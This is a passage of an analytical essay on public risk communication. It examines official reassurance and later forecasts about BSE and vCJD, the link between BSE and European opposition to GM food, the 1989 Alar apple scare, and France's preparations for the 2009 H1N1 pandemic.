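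On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that doctors had found a new form of CJD in ten younger people. He said the government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The government barred cattle over 30 months old from the food supply and destroyed several million of them over the following years.

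### Why officials reassured people

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, and two colleagues spent 30 months on the inquiry and published 16 volumes. They concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the danger to people was remote, and they worried that the public would overreact and ruin the beef industry. The inquiry wrote that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", as quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*. Many people who could see that a risk existed had felt that way too.

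The belief that the risk was low was defensible in 1989. Phillips and his colleagues objected to the campaign of reassurance that officials based on that belief, and Lord Phillips said that constant reassurances had misled the public. This finding is less dramatic than a cover-up but more useful, because honest people can make the same mistake.

Fear of causing alarm affected decisions as well as speeches. In the first half of 1987 the agriculture ministry restricted information about the new disease, partly out of concern for exports. Advisory committees repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid worrying people, which the inquiry said a committee should never do. Officials also had not explained to the people enforcing the precautions that the disease might endanger humans. A slaughterhouse worker who believed the offal ban was a formality had little reason to remove every piece of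 spinal cord. In SARF's terms, officials weakened the signal for both the public and the enforcers, which may have increased the danger.

The agriculture ministry also had the conflicting duties of helping farmers and protecting the people who ate their produce. In response to BSE, the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency in 2000. The inquiry also found that the slow appointment of expert committees had delayed effective action, according to the trade publication Just Food. The most general of Phillips's 167 recommendations was that governments should take precautions against a new disease before they are sure that it harms people, because "uncertainty can justify action".

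According to the inquiry, the public felt betrayed when Dorrell made his statement, and the government lost credibility on questions of risk. This was the judgment of three well-informed people, not a measurement of trust before and after 1996, but it is plausible because millions of people had eaten beef while ministers told them it was safe.

### Forecasts from 63 deaths to 136,000

After March 1996, forecasters tried to estimate how many people would die. Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist then at Oxford, later told Prospect that they did not know how infectious the meat was or how long people took to fall ill after eating it.

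Suppose that 14 people have fallen ill so far. If they are half of everyone who ever will, the final total will be 28. If they are one in a thousand, because nearly all the infected are still incubating the disease, it will be 14,000. Forecasters cannot distinguish these situations from the early case numbers, which are the same in both. They can only wait, because with a long incubation period cases go on rising for years.

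In January 1997, when Simon Cousens of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine presented a projection to the press, the human form of mad cow disease had 14 known victims. Leff, who covered the event, reported that Britons feared these were the first signs of an enormous epidemic. The Independent reported new forecasts that put the probable toll between 1,000 and 10,000, perhaps spread over 30 years. Peter Smith, a government adviser and one of the forecasters, warned that a clear picture could take up to four years to emerge. He said that the longer the number of cases stayed small, the sooner scientists could rule out the worst.

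In January 2000 Oxford scientists estimated that there would be at most 14,000 CJD cases, provided that the rate of new cases did not rise over the next year. FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000), from a farming news service, presented this as good news. But deaths rose from 15 in 1999 to 28 in 2000, so the condition did not hold. Later that year Anderson's group estimated that the final toll would be between 63 and 136,000. The low figure was roughly the number of people who die each year falling off ladders, while the high one would have been Britain's worst health crisis since the 1918 flu. Ingham (2003), writing for Agence France-Presse, recalled that the epidemiologists had "triggered alarm" by admitting how little they knew.

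The alarm came mainly from the upper figure. In 2001 researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine argued that the disease would kill about 100 people a year and no more than a few thousand in all. They accepted that millions might be infected, but this could fit the small number of cases only if the average incubation period was longer than a human life. Most of the infected would then die of something else first. Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* compared this with a rival group's estimate of "closer to 136,000" deaths, presenting the top of a very wide range as a prediction.

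Another model from 2001 came close to the actual toll. It was based on the assumptions that children under 15 were the most susceptible and that the incubation period was about 17 years. The expected total was about 205 victims, with a 95 percent chance of no more than 403. Cousens, whose own team had recently estimated that the epidemic could claim thousands, told innovations-report that he was surprised anyone could be so certain. His doubt was reasonable, since the forecast depended on an assumed incubation period that later studies put several years lower. Nobody in 2001 could have shown that this forecast was better than the others.

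A forecast from early 2002 was much further from what happened. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that between 110 and 150,000 people could die if BSE had got into British sheep. FWi reported it under the headline *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*. Ferguson said his team had made pessimistic assumptions and had not tried to estimate how likely it was that sheep had the disease. Nobody has since found BSE in the national flock. As with swine flu in 1976, the public heard how bad the disaster could be but not how likely it was.

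Meanwhile, forecasts of deaths from infected beef were falling fast. Using cases up to the end of 2000, Ghani and colleagues calculated an upper limit of about 50,000 future deaths. A year later, their upper limit was 7,000. With the deaths of 2002 included, it was 540, and their best estimate was 40. They attributed the drop entirely to two years of declining deaths and the stable ages of the victims. The forecasts they published in 2003 can be checked against the official count.

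| Period | Forecast deaths (95% range) | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 20 (3–70) | 32 |
| 2003–2008 | 40 (8–138) | 44 |
| 2003–2080 | 40 (9–540) | 57 by February 2025 |

The actual totals include a few deaths the model did not cover, such as those of people infected by blood transfusion. Even so, the researchers had a roughly accurate forecast seven years after the announcement.

The number of silent carriers in Britain remains uncertain. Researchers who tested stored appendixes from operations found abnormal prion protein in about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, which would mean between 15,000 and 35,000 carriers across the British population. But the protein also turned up in samples from before 1980 and in people born after 1996, when strict food controls were in force, so it may not be a sign of infection from beef. Concern about carriers helped to keep forecasts high for years.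 In 2010 Garske and Ghani, in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, predicted a further peak of around 11 cases a year, with a range from 1 to 65. Ten people died of vCJD between 2010 and 2016, and none has since.

Roberts and colleagues now put the chance of no further British cases at 48 percent and expect 2.7 more on average. Their deliberately pessimistic scenario has 65 more. *Variant CJD*, a review written 25 years after doctors first described the disease, is more cautious. It notes that doctors could mistake vCJD in people over 65 for other kinds of dementia, and that British hospitals now carry out fewer autopsies.

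### Underplayed, then feared too much

By the outcome test, officials underplayed the risk before 1996, because they said that beef was safe and 178 people died. By the evidence test, their record is mixed. The Southwood working party's estimate was reasonable when it was made, and the feed and offal bans were justified even though nobody had proved any danger to people. The reassurance was not justified, because "most unlikely" does not mean "safe", and it became less defensible after the cat fell ill in 1990. Much of the harm had probably been done by then, however, because Dorrell's advisers linked the first cases to food that people ate before the offal ban of 1989. The burger therefore did more to destroy trust than to cause deaths.

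By the outcome test, the warnings after 1996 overstated the danger. The forecast of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths was too high, as were the fears based on the figure of 136,000. The true toll did fall within the range of 63 to 136,000, but the range was so wide that this is little evidence of accuracy. The preparedness paradox does not explain the gap, because the forecasters were counting people who had already eaten infected beef, and no measure taken after 1996 could undo that. Precautions may have helped more with blood. Three people fell ill after transfusions from infected donors, but there have been no known transmissions since 1999, when blood services began removing white cells from all donated blood.

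The forecasters pass the evidence test because they said how little they knew, explained which missing facts made the range so wide, and lowered their estimates as deaths declined. The cull is harder to judge. If about 500,000 infected cattle led to fewer than 200 deaths, the much smaller number still entering the food supply in 1996 would probably have caused only a handful more deaths. But nobody knew that ratio in 1996, and a government that had just been wrong about beef could not credibly ask people to wait and see.

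Roberts and colleagues suggest reviewing old controls, such as using disposable instruments for some operations, because the risk is now so low. The persistence of these controls fits the conjecture that officials who have been blamed for doing too little will later do too much, although uncertainty about silent carriers was also a reason for caution.

People who remember the burger therefore have a reason to distrust reassurance about AI, while people who remember the figure of 136,000 deaths have a reason to distrust scientists who predict disaster from a mathematical model.

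### Did BSE turn Europeans against GM food?

Genetically modified (GM) food arrived in Europe in 1996, the year of Dorrell's announcement. That autumn, American exporters began shipping soya that Monsanto had modified to survive weedkiller, mixed with ordinary soya. Opposition grew over the next three years. In Britain it peaked in early 1999, some months after the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

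Many officials and people in the industry blamed the dispute over GM food on BSE, which they thought had destroyed trust in food regulators. If they were right, this was a large ripple effect, with distrust spreading from a cattle disease to an unrelated technology. That is plausible because the same governments vouched for both beef and GM food, and both times told people that there was no evidence of harm. The British participants in the later fracking studies reasoned in the same way when they brought up old assurances of safety.

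The best-known study of the question is the PABE project (Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe, 2001). Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and interviewed people involved in GM policy. One of the ten "myths" they said policymakers believed about the public was that BSE was to blame for its distrust. Participants often mentioned BSE, but they saw it as typical of how institutions behave, not as an exceptional failure that had changed their view of institutions. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM food, who would profit from it, and who would be responsible if it caused harm years later. They did not demand zero risk, but it bothered them that experts would not admit to uncertainty.

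Focus groups are good at showing how people argue, but they cannot establish what caused an opinion. Someone may cite BSE because it changed their mind, or because it is the most vivid example of something they already believed.

Sales in Britain provide better evidence on timing. In February 1996, a month before Dorrell's statement, two supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM and was cheaper than ordinary purée. It sold well through the worst of the beef crisis and for about two years afterwards, until the GM controversy took off. If BSE had made people unwilling to trust regulators about new foods, sales should have suffered in 1996, but they fell only when alarming reports appeared about GM food in particular.

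The surveys by Frewer, Miles and Marsh also suggest that GM coverage had an effect of its own, because perceived risk rose and fell while trust in the regulators did not change. However, the surveys began after the BSE announcement, so distrust could already have been high and stayed high.

Comparisons between countries do not fit the BSE explanation well either. Britain had by far the most BSE, but in the 1999 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, Greeks were the most opposed to GM food, two years before Greece recorded its first case. In Austria, about 1.2 million people signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before the country first found BSE in its own cattle. People in both countries had seen the news from Britain, so BSE may still have influenced them. Eurobarometer surveys also show that optimism about biotechnology declined through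 most of the 1990s, starting before the 1996 BSE crisis.

The opposition also has several explanations that do not depend on BSE. The first GM crops helped farmers and seed companies but offered shoppers nothing they could notice, except for the cheap tomato purée, which they bought. Mixed shipments of GM and conventional soya took away people's choice, which angered many who might not have minded a labelled product. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops' effects on wildlife and the power of companies like Monsanto, and supermarkets competed to be the first to go GM-free.

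Distrust of regulators may also be partly a result of disliking GM food. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) used a British survey to test whether trust shaped people's views of GM food or the other way round. Their results fitted better with people who already disliked the technology being less inclined to trust those in charge of it. A survey link between distrust and dislike of GM food is therefore weak evidence that BSE turned people against GM food by damaging their trust.

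BSE gave opponents of GM food a powerful argument and probably made official assurances less persuasive, especially in Britain. It was probably not the main cause of the opposition, since people bought GM food after the scandal when it was cheap and clearly labelled, and some of the strongest resistance came from countries with no BSE of their own. None of the well-known studies surveyed the same people about GM food before and after March 1996, which could have measured the effect directly.

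## The pesticide Alar on American apples, 1989

In February 1989, many Americans stopped buying apples after the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on the fruit, could cause cancer in children. By the end of the year the manufacturer had withdrawn Alar from food crops. A few years later American journalists were using "Alar" as shorthand for a baseless scare, although regulators never changed their view that the risk had been too high.

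### What the regulators already thought

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a growth regulator made by Uniroyal Chemical Company. It kept apples on the tree longer and made them firmer and redder. It stayed in the flesh, so washing and peeling did not remove it, and it ended up in juice and apple sauce. Scientists worried mainly about a related chemical, UDMH (unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine). Commercial Alar contained traces of UDMH, and more formed when manufacturers heated treated apples or when people digested them.

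The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a special review in 1984 because Alar and UDMH had caused tumours in laboratory animals. In September 1985 it proposed to end all uses on food. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*, both sides agreed that the case depended on a single mouse study from 1977. Uniroyal objected that the mice had received only one dose and that it was far too large. The EPA's scientific advisory panel decided that the animal data were too weak to calculate a risk. The agency could have overruled the panel, but it ordered Uniroyal to pay for better experiments and meanwhile reduced the amount of Alar that growers could use.

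By January 1989 the EPA had estimated from interim results that Alar in the diet would cause up to 49 extra cancers for every million people exposed over a lifetime. It normally regarded a risk of one in a million as negligible. On 1 February it announced that it would move towards a ban, but it also allowed Alar to be used on apples for another 18 months, saying the delay posed no unreasonable risk. The EPA's own account in the Federal Register (1992) shows that it had decided to act against Alar before *60 Minutes* covered the pesticide.

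NRDC's *All About Alar* notes that Gerber had already stopped accepting treated apples for baby food by 1986, and Mott's had done the same for its juice.

### What viewers heard

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had already sued the EPA over Alar, spent two years combining government data on pesticide residues with data on what small children eat. It published the results on 27 February as *Intolerable Risk*. Its public relations firm, Fenton Communications, had given *60 Minutes* the story first, and about 40 million people watched the segment, "'A' Is for Apple", the evening before the report came out.

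The reporter Ed Bradley opened the *60 Minutes* broadcast by calling Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), quotes the programme's claims that eight pesticides together would give cancer to about one preschool child in 4,000, and that the EPA knew one chemical would cause cancer in thousands of children. Friedman (1994), in *The Media, Risk Assessment and Numbers*, counted twelve numbers, or words standing in for numbers, in the first two minutes. Nobody on the programme explained how scientists had arrived at the figures or how sure they were.

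Other bodies had very different figures for Alar.

| Source of estimate | Exposure | Extra cancers per million |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1989 | Preschool years, average child | about 250 |
| NRDC, 1989 | Preschool years, heavy consumers of apple juice and sauce | about 910 |
| EPA, January 1989 | Lifetime, general population | 49 |
| EPA, 1992 | Lifetime, general population | 26 |
| Consumers Union, 1989 | Based on its own tests of apples | 5 |
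| California's agriculture department, 1989 | Not stated | under 0.2 |

The Consumers Union figure comes from SourceWatch's *Alar and apples*. California's figure appeared in the Los Angeles Times article *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989), in which a state official called the NRDC's numbers "irresponsible fear-mongering".

### Why the numbers differed

Analysts calculate this kind of risk by multiplying the dose people receive by the chemical's potency, which is the extra risk per unit of daily dose. The NRDC used a potency for UDMH that the EPA had published in 1987, based on early mouse research that the EPA's own advisers had thought unfit for the purpose. By January 1989 the EPA had a lower potency estimate from the new experiments. John Moore, the agency's acting chief, reasonably complained that the NRDC had relied on data that peer reviewers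 had rejected, although the EPA itself had published the figure.

The two sides also used different food surveys. The EPA relied on one from 1977, and the NRDC on one from 1985 that had a smaller sample and found preschool children eating 30 percent more fruit. In HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, Wendy Gordon, who defends the NRDC, argues that the newer survey was the better choice. She is probably right, but she does not answer Moore's complaint about potency.

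Gordon also writes that the estimates were "remarkably similar", because the NRDC's figure of 250 is only about five times the EPA's 49. But the EPA's estimate covered a lifetime of eating apples, while the NRDC's covered only those eaten before the age of six. If the EPA's 49 cancers had built up evenly over 70 years, about four would have come from the preschool years, making the NRDC's figure some 60 times higher. Young children eat more apple for their weight than adults, so the true gap was smaller, but still much wider than five to one. This may be why Moore spoke of differences of up to 100 times.

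Estimates of how much Alar was on the market also conflicted. The government claimed that growers had used it on only 5 percent of the 1988 crop. Days after the broadcast, Consumers Union reported that its own tests had detected Alar in more than half of the fresh apples it sampled and in about three out of four samples of juice sold for adults. Its test was much more sensitive than the Food and Drug Administration's.

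The deepest disagreement was about the effects of very small doses. In one of Uniroyal's new studies, 9 percent of the untreated male mice had tumours in the blood vessels of the liver, compared with 67 percent of those given UDMH at 40 parts per million in their water. Those mice swallowed about 7.3 milligrams per kilogram a day. The EPA's 1992 figures imply that the average American had been getting about 0.00006 milligrams per kilogram a day, roughly 130,000 times less. The EPA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so even the smallest dose carries some risk. If that is correct, a tiny dose given to 200 million people still causes some cancers, but it may have caused none if UDMH does not cause cancer below a certain dose.

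An expert meeting convened by the UN's food and health agencies looked at the same experiments in 1991 and took the second approach. Caroldi records in *Daminozide* that the experts accepted that UDMH had caused tumours in rodents, but suspected that the highest doses had simply been poisoning the mice. They kept their existing figure for the safe daily intake of daminozide, provided that it contained very little UDMH. The EPA halved its estimate of the risk in 1992 and acknowledged that its methods might overstate it, but still judged that Alar on food had posed an unreasonable risk. The two bodies had the same tumour counts but different policies on how to treat uncertainty.

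### Apples without Alar

Schools in ten cities, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, immediately took apples off the menu. The apple industry put its lost sales at more than $100 million, and some estimates were close to $250 million. In Washington State, which grew more than half the nation's apples, university economists cited by The Spokesman-Review put the loss at $133 million, and some growers lost their homes.

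This reaction went further than the NRDC had asked. Its scientist Lawrie Mott said at the report's launch that it was not meant to scare parents away from feeding their children fruit, and that avoiding apples alone would not protect the children. Many parents seem to have reacted to a small increase in lifetime cancer risk as if the fruit were poisonous.

Some evidence suggests that shoppers reacted more moderately than the school bans imply. In *Consumer Perspectives on Food Safety Issues* (1991), van Ravenswaay and Hoehn describe their study of apple sales around New York City. They compared demand with what they would have expected without the scare, and calculated that shoppers would have paid about 30 percent more for apples free of Alar. Given the risks reported in local newspapers, shoppers would have been paying about $4 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million annual risk of cancer, which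 is in line with what people pay for seat belts and smoke detectors. The calculation assumes that shoppers believed the newspapers' figures, but nobody checked whether they did.

Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June 1989, a month after the EPA proposed to cancel those uses. In October the company asked the agency to cancel them, and EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced in November that the agency would agree. Because Uniroyal gave way, it never had to defend Alar at a hearing, where both sides would have argued over the evidence. The claim that the government banned Alar and the claim that a panic drove a safe product off the market both leave out part of this history.

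The outcome test cannot settle whether the scare was overblown. About 200,000 in every million Americans die of cancer, so even if the NRDC was right, nobody could detect an extra 250 cases per million spread over several decades. In 1976, by contrast, everybody could see that swine flu had not arrived. The decision to withdraw Alar passes the evidence test fairly easily, because the chemical mainly improved the look and handling of the fruit, and the president of the International Apple Institute said in 1990 that losing it was "not a major catastrophe for growers". The warnings that thousands of children were doomed fail the test, because they depended on a discredited potency figure and viewers heard none of the doubts.

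### The growers go to court

In November 1990, eleven Washington growers sued CBS, the NRDC and Fenton for product disparagement on behalf of about 4,700 growers. To win, they had to prove that a defendant knowingly published a false statement about the product and meant to cause financial harm. The court dismissed the claims against the NRDC and Fenton in 1992 and ruled for CBS in 1993. An appeals court upheld the ruling for CBS in 1995, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1996.

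The growers argued that no one had studied whether Alar causes cancer in people. The judges replied that scientists routinely use animal tests to assess human risk, so the lack of human studies did not make the broadcast false. The growers also asked the court to judge the overall impression the programme left, but the judges would consider only individual statements. They thought broadcasters could not otherwise predict what might get them sued.

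The judges decided only that the growers had failed to prove the broadcast's statements false. They noted that the growers had not attacked the studies, and no court weighed the NRDC's potency figure against the EPA's. Defenders of the broadcast still often present the rulings as vindication. *How 'Bout Them Apples?* (1999), by Wiles, Cook and colleagues at the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against pesticides, cites the verdicts and says that CBS and the NRDC were right on the science.

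Farm groups meanwhile asked state legislatures for a law that was easier to use. From 1991 on, a series of states passed food-disparagement laws, which let producers sue people who spread false claims that a perishable food is unsafe. Wiles and colleagues portray these laws as a response to the farm lobby's defeat in court, but the first passed two years before the ruling for CBS. At least one of the laws defined false information as anything not based on reliable scientific facts or data, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Under such a definition, a producer might win by showing that a warning had poor support, without proving it wrong. Many early warnings have poor support, including the first suspicions about BSE.

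About a dozen states had such laws by 1996, and critics feared that they would deter reporting on food safety. Colorado's governor vetoed one for that reason. In the best-known test, Texas cattle producers sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey over a programme about mad cow disease and lost in 1998. Food Safety News' *Alar Case Is Precedent for BPI v. ABC* (2012) called the Alar ruling the most important precedent for a beef company's suit against ABC News.

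### How "Alar" came to mean a false alarm

For *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, the journalist Elliott Negin searched a database in 1996 for recent uses of "Alar" with "scare" and found more than 160 in about eighteen months. Roughly 80 pieces commented on whether Alar had been dangerous, and all but a handful treated the scare as unfounded. Nearly half of the mentions came in coverage of food-disparagement laws. Lobbyists for these laws were using Alar as their main example of why farmers needed protection, so readers often got the lobbyists' version of the story.

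Interested parties had been promoting that version since 1989. The apple industry hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose first advertisement claimed that a person would have to eat a boxcar of treated apples every day to be harmed. The comparison fairly describes the dose the mice received, but it ignores the EPA's assumption that small doses carry small risks. Gordon reports that an official of the apple institute later conceded in public that the argument was dishonest. A version of it still appeared in 1996, when the *Des Moines Register* repeated without challenge that a child would need as many as 800 apples a day. The EPA had called this kind of statement "nonsense" the year before. The Minnesota Flower Growers Bulletin (1991) stated that there was "not a shred of credible scientific evidence" that Alar had endangered anyone. Flower growers had an interest in the question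 because the EPA had allowed them to keep using daminozide.

The American Council on Science and Health, or ACSH (2009), was the most persistent promoter of the view that Alar was a bogus health scare. Its strongest evidence is that the EPA's panel found the early studies inadequate and that a British advisory committee reached a similar view in 1989, and both points are accurate. ACSH's president, Elizabeth Whelan, wrote to the *Columbia Journalism Review* that virtually every reputable scientific body, including the World Health Organization, agreed that Alar on apples had never posed a risk. Negin replied that the American Medical Association and the National Cancer Institute, which she had also named, had issued no official statement, and that ACSH's funders included Uniroyal. He added that the WHO's experts had found UDMH to be a carcinogen. Neither of them mentioned that the 1991 meeting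 had accepted the tumour findings but kept its safe daily limit.

ACSH's funding does not make it wrong, and the other side had interests too. The NRDC ran its own publicity campaign, with the actress Meryl Streep as its best-known voice. Wiles and colleagues, who dedicated their report to the NRDC, claim that a 1993 National Academy of Sciences study confirmed "the central lesson of Alar", that children need extra protection from pesticides. That finding supports the NRDC's general argument about children's diets, but not its estimate for Alar. Congress requested the study in 1988, before the scare, as the National Research Council explains.

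Newspapers gave readers little help in judging between the two. *Alar and apples*, a study of thirteen newspapers by Friedman, Villamil and colleagues, found very few risk figures and even fewer explanations of why the estimates differed. It concludes that reporters covered the conflict instead of the science behind it. Readers who remembered only that experts had quarrelled and growers had gone bankrupt could easily accept whatever summary they came across later. Most often, that summary was that the scare had been baseless. In 1996, for example, a Virginia newspaper called it "the bogus Alar scare".

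Even people trying to correct the record got details wrong. The environmental writer Donella Meadows, rebutting the legend, slightly misstated Negin's count when she wrote that he had found 160 references in 80 articles from 1995. Alar is not among the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as regulatory false alarms. Someone who cites it today as a proven false alarm, in an argument about food or AI, has probably picked up that conclusion without seeing the disputed estimates.

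## The 2009 H1N1 pandemic and France's mask stockpile

In 2005 governments began to prepare for an avian flu pandemic. The pandemic that came in 2009 was swine flu, and it killed far fewer people than the planners had feared. In France, critics attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much vaccine and too many masks. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, nearly all the masks were gone. Some French politicians believe the attacks on Bachelot frightened later officials out of preparing, which would make this a rare case of a scare weakening a country's defences against the next hazard.

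### Preparing for avian flu

The avian flu virus H5N1 spread quickly among birds in 2005. People rarely caught it and almost never passed it on, but about 60 percent of those with a confirmed infection died. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked its member states to prepare in case the virus began to spread easily between people.

France responded by storing masks, because no vaccine or suitable drug existed for H5N1. In 2020, a commission of inquiry of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reconstructed the history of this stock. Planners assumed that a pandemic would infect up to 30 percent of the population, or about 20 million people, and that every patient would need a box of 50 surgical masks. That gave a target of one billion surgical masks, which mainly stop the wearer from spreading droplets. The planners wanted another billion of the tighter FFP2 masks, which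 protect the wearer, for nurses, police officers, customs staff and others whose work would expose them.

Xavier Bertrand, the health minister from 2005 to 2007, told senators that his Chinese counterpart had warned him not to rely on China, because if an epidemic struck there, China would supply itself first, as France would in its place. The government therefore signed contracts with French manufacturers. In 2007 parliament created an agency, Éprus, to manage the emergency stocks, and by 2009 France had about 1.7 billion masks.

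Other countries were preparing too, and 74 percent had a pandemic plan when the new virus appeared. An outside committee reviewed this planning in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written *The Swine Flu Affair* three decades earlier. The committee concluded that planners had thought mostly about H5N1. Planners expected a virus that killed many of its victims but spread poorly, so that quick treatment with antiviral drugs might stop an outbreak at its source. The 2009 virus reached several countries within days, and the vast majority of people who caught it did not need hospital care.

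Some of the fear of H5N1 carried over to the 2009 H1N1 virus. In *Influenza-attributable deaths in south-eastern France (1999 to 2010)*, researchers complain that scientists and journalists kept confusing the two viruses, which amplified that year's dire predictions.

### The declaration of 11 June

A new strain of H1N1 emerged in Mexico in the spring of 2009. Nine countries had reported infections by 29 April, and 74 had by 11 June, when WHO declared a pandemic by moving to Phase 6, the top of its alert scale.

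The declaration activated "sleeping contracts" that several European governments had signed with vaccine makers. Weeks earlier, WHO had changed the description of a pandemic on its website. Until early May the site described worldwide epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Under the new description, a pandemic could be mild or severe.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and politician, argued that WHO had lowered the threshold to make the declaration possible. A WHO spokeswoman replied that the old wording had been an error and that the definition depended only on how widely a disease had spread. WHO's review committee accepted this explanation but criticised the agency for changing the text without notice and for being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion.

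WHO also withheld the names of the experts who advised it on the emergency. It wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspect it had something to hide. When it published the names in August 2010, it disclosed that five committee members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which it had thought serious enough to exclude them.

### How many people died

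By the end of August 2010, countries had reported 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths from the virus. The count missed many deaths because doctors test only a minority of the people who die of flu. Others die of a bacterial infection that follows flu, or of a heart or lung condition that it makes worse, and nobody records flu as the cause. Ordinary flu seasons kill far more people than the reported figure, so many observers wondered why the pandemic had caused such alarm.

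Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, estimated the deaths missing from the laboratory count. They used death records from 20 countries to calculate how far respiratory deaths rose above their usual seasonal pattern while the virus was circulating. They then projected the results to the rest of the world, using indicators such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. They estimated between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the laboratory count. WHO paid for the study and had an interest in the answer, but an earlier team using a different method had reached a similar range.

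An average flu season before the pandemic killed an estimated 148,000 to 249,000 people, calculated by the same method, so the total for 2009 was not unusual. But the victims were much younger. People under 65 accounted for 62 to 85 percent of deaths in 2009, compared with 19 percent in an ordinary season. The central estimates imply that the pandemic killed about 117,000 people under 65 in nine months, nearly three times as many as an ordinary season.

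Death rates also varied greatly between regions. Argentina and Mexico had about 5 respiratory deaths per 100,000 people. France, Germany and Spain averaged 0.3, which would be about 200 deaths in a country the size of France. People in France and Argentina could therefore reasonably remember the pandemic very differently.

The preparedness paradox explains little of this. Simonsen and colleagues did not include the pandemic vaccine among the possible reasons for the regional differences, because it arrived too late to matter in 2009. Antiviral drugs, intensive care and public health measures may have saved some lives.

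### Two verdicts on WHO

The most damaging criticism came from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician, examined the response for its Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), Flynn argued that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason. The Assembly adopted his conclusions on 24 June 2010. In its own *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), it said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic. Members feared that the public would lose confidence in health advice, which could be disastrous in a worse pandemic.

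Fineberg's committee reported the following year and took the opposite view, insisting that the early alarm be judged by the evidence available at the time. Among the first 899 patients in a study of Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009 scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle and top of that range proved five times too high, but governments had to order vaccine well before anyone could know that.

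The two inquiries also differed on whether drug companies had influenced WHO. Flynn had good reason to be suspicious, since WHO would not give him the names of its advisers, but he had no direct evidence. WHO set up Fineberg's committee, so its findings call for caution, but WHO gave the members unrestricted access to internal documents. They interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced any decision. They also noted that WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to enrich vaccine makers.

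Flynn's criticism that WHO failed to revise its assessment was better supported. He quoted Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic preparations until 2007 and believed that the agency had missed the signs from the southern hemisphere's winter. Those signs were mixed, as New Zealand had few deaths while Argentina's death rate was many times higher. But WHO did a poor job of telling the public about this uncertainty. The WHO review found that the agency had no consistent measure of severity and that it stopped its routine press conferences after declaring Phase 6. People heard that the world was at the highest level of alert, but few knew that the level had nothing to do with how deadly the virus was. American officials had similarly raised the alarm in 1976 without stating a probability.

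The 2009 pandemic was milder than feared early that year, especially in Europe. The alarm was still reasonable given the evidence at the time, though WHO explained it poorly. Strictly speaking, it was not a false alarm, because the pandemic did take place.

### Vaccine that few French people wanted

France prepared for mass vaccination. The government decided to buy 94 million doses for 65 million inhabitants, according to *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability*, a study of vaccination in Marseille. That was enough to give 47 million people two doses each. The first deliveries came in October 2009. Partly to save money, the government offered the vaccine only at special centres instead of through the family doctors who usually give flu shots.

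Few French adults wanted the H1N1 vaccine. Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues (2010), in *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*, surveyed 2,253 adults in November 2009 and found that only 17 percent had received the vaccine or intended to. Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues (2012), in *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries*, found that 12 percent of French adults had been vaccinated by the turn of the year, against 11 percent of Germans and 41 percent of Americans. France was therefore not unusual among its neighbours. The United States had the highest uptake of the five countries surveyed, so whatever Americans remembered of 1976 did not produce a general refusal in 2009.

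The French had several reasons to hesitate over vaccination. In November only a third of them thought the disease was severe, and for most it was not. *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza*, a survey of French households, suggests that doubts about the vaccine also mattered, because regulators had approved it through a fast procedure and it contained adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response. The researchers thought the special vaccination centres might have been another important reason.

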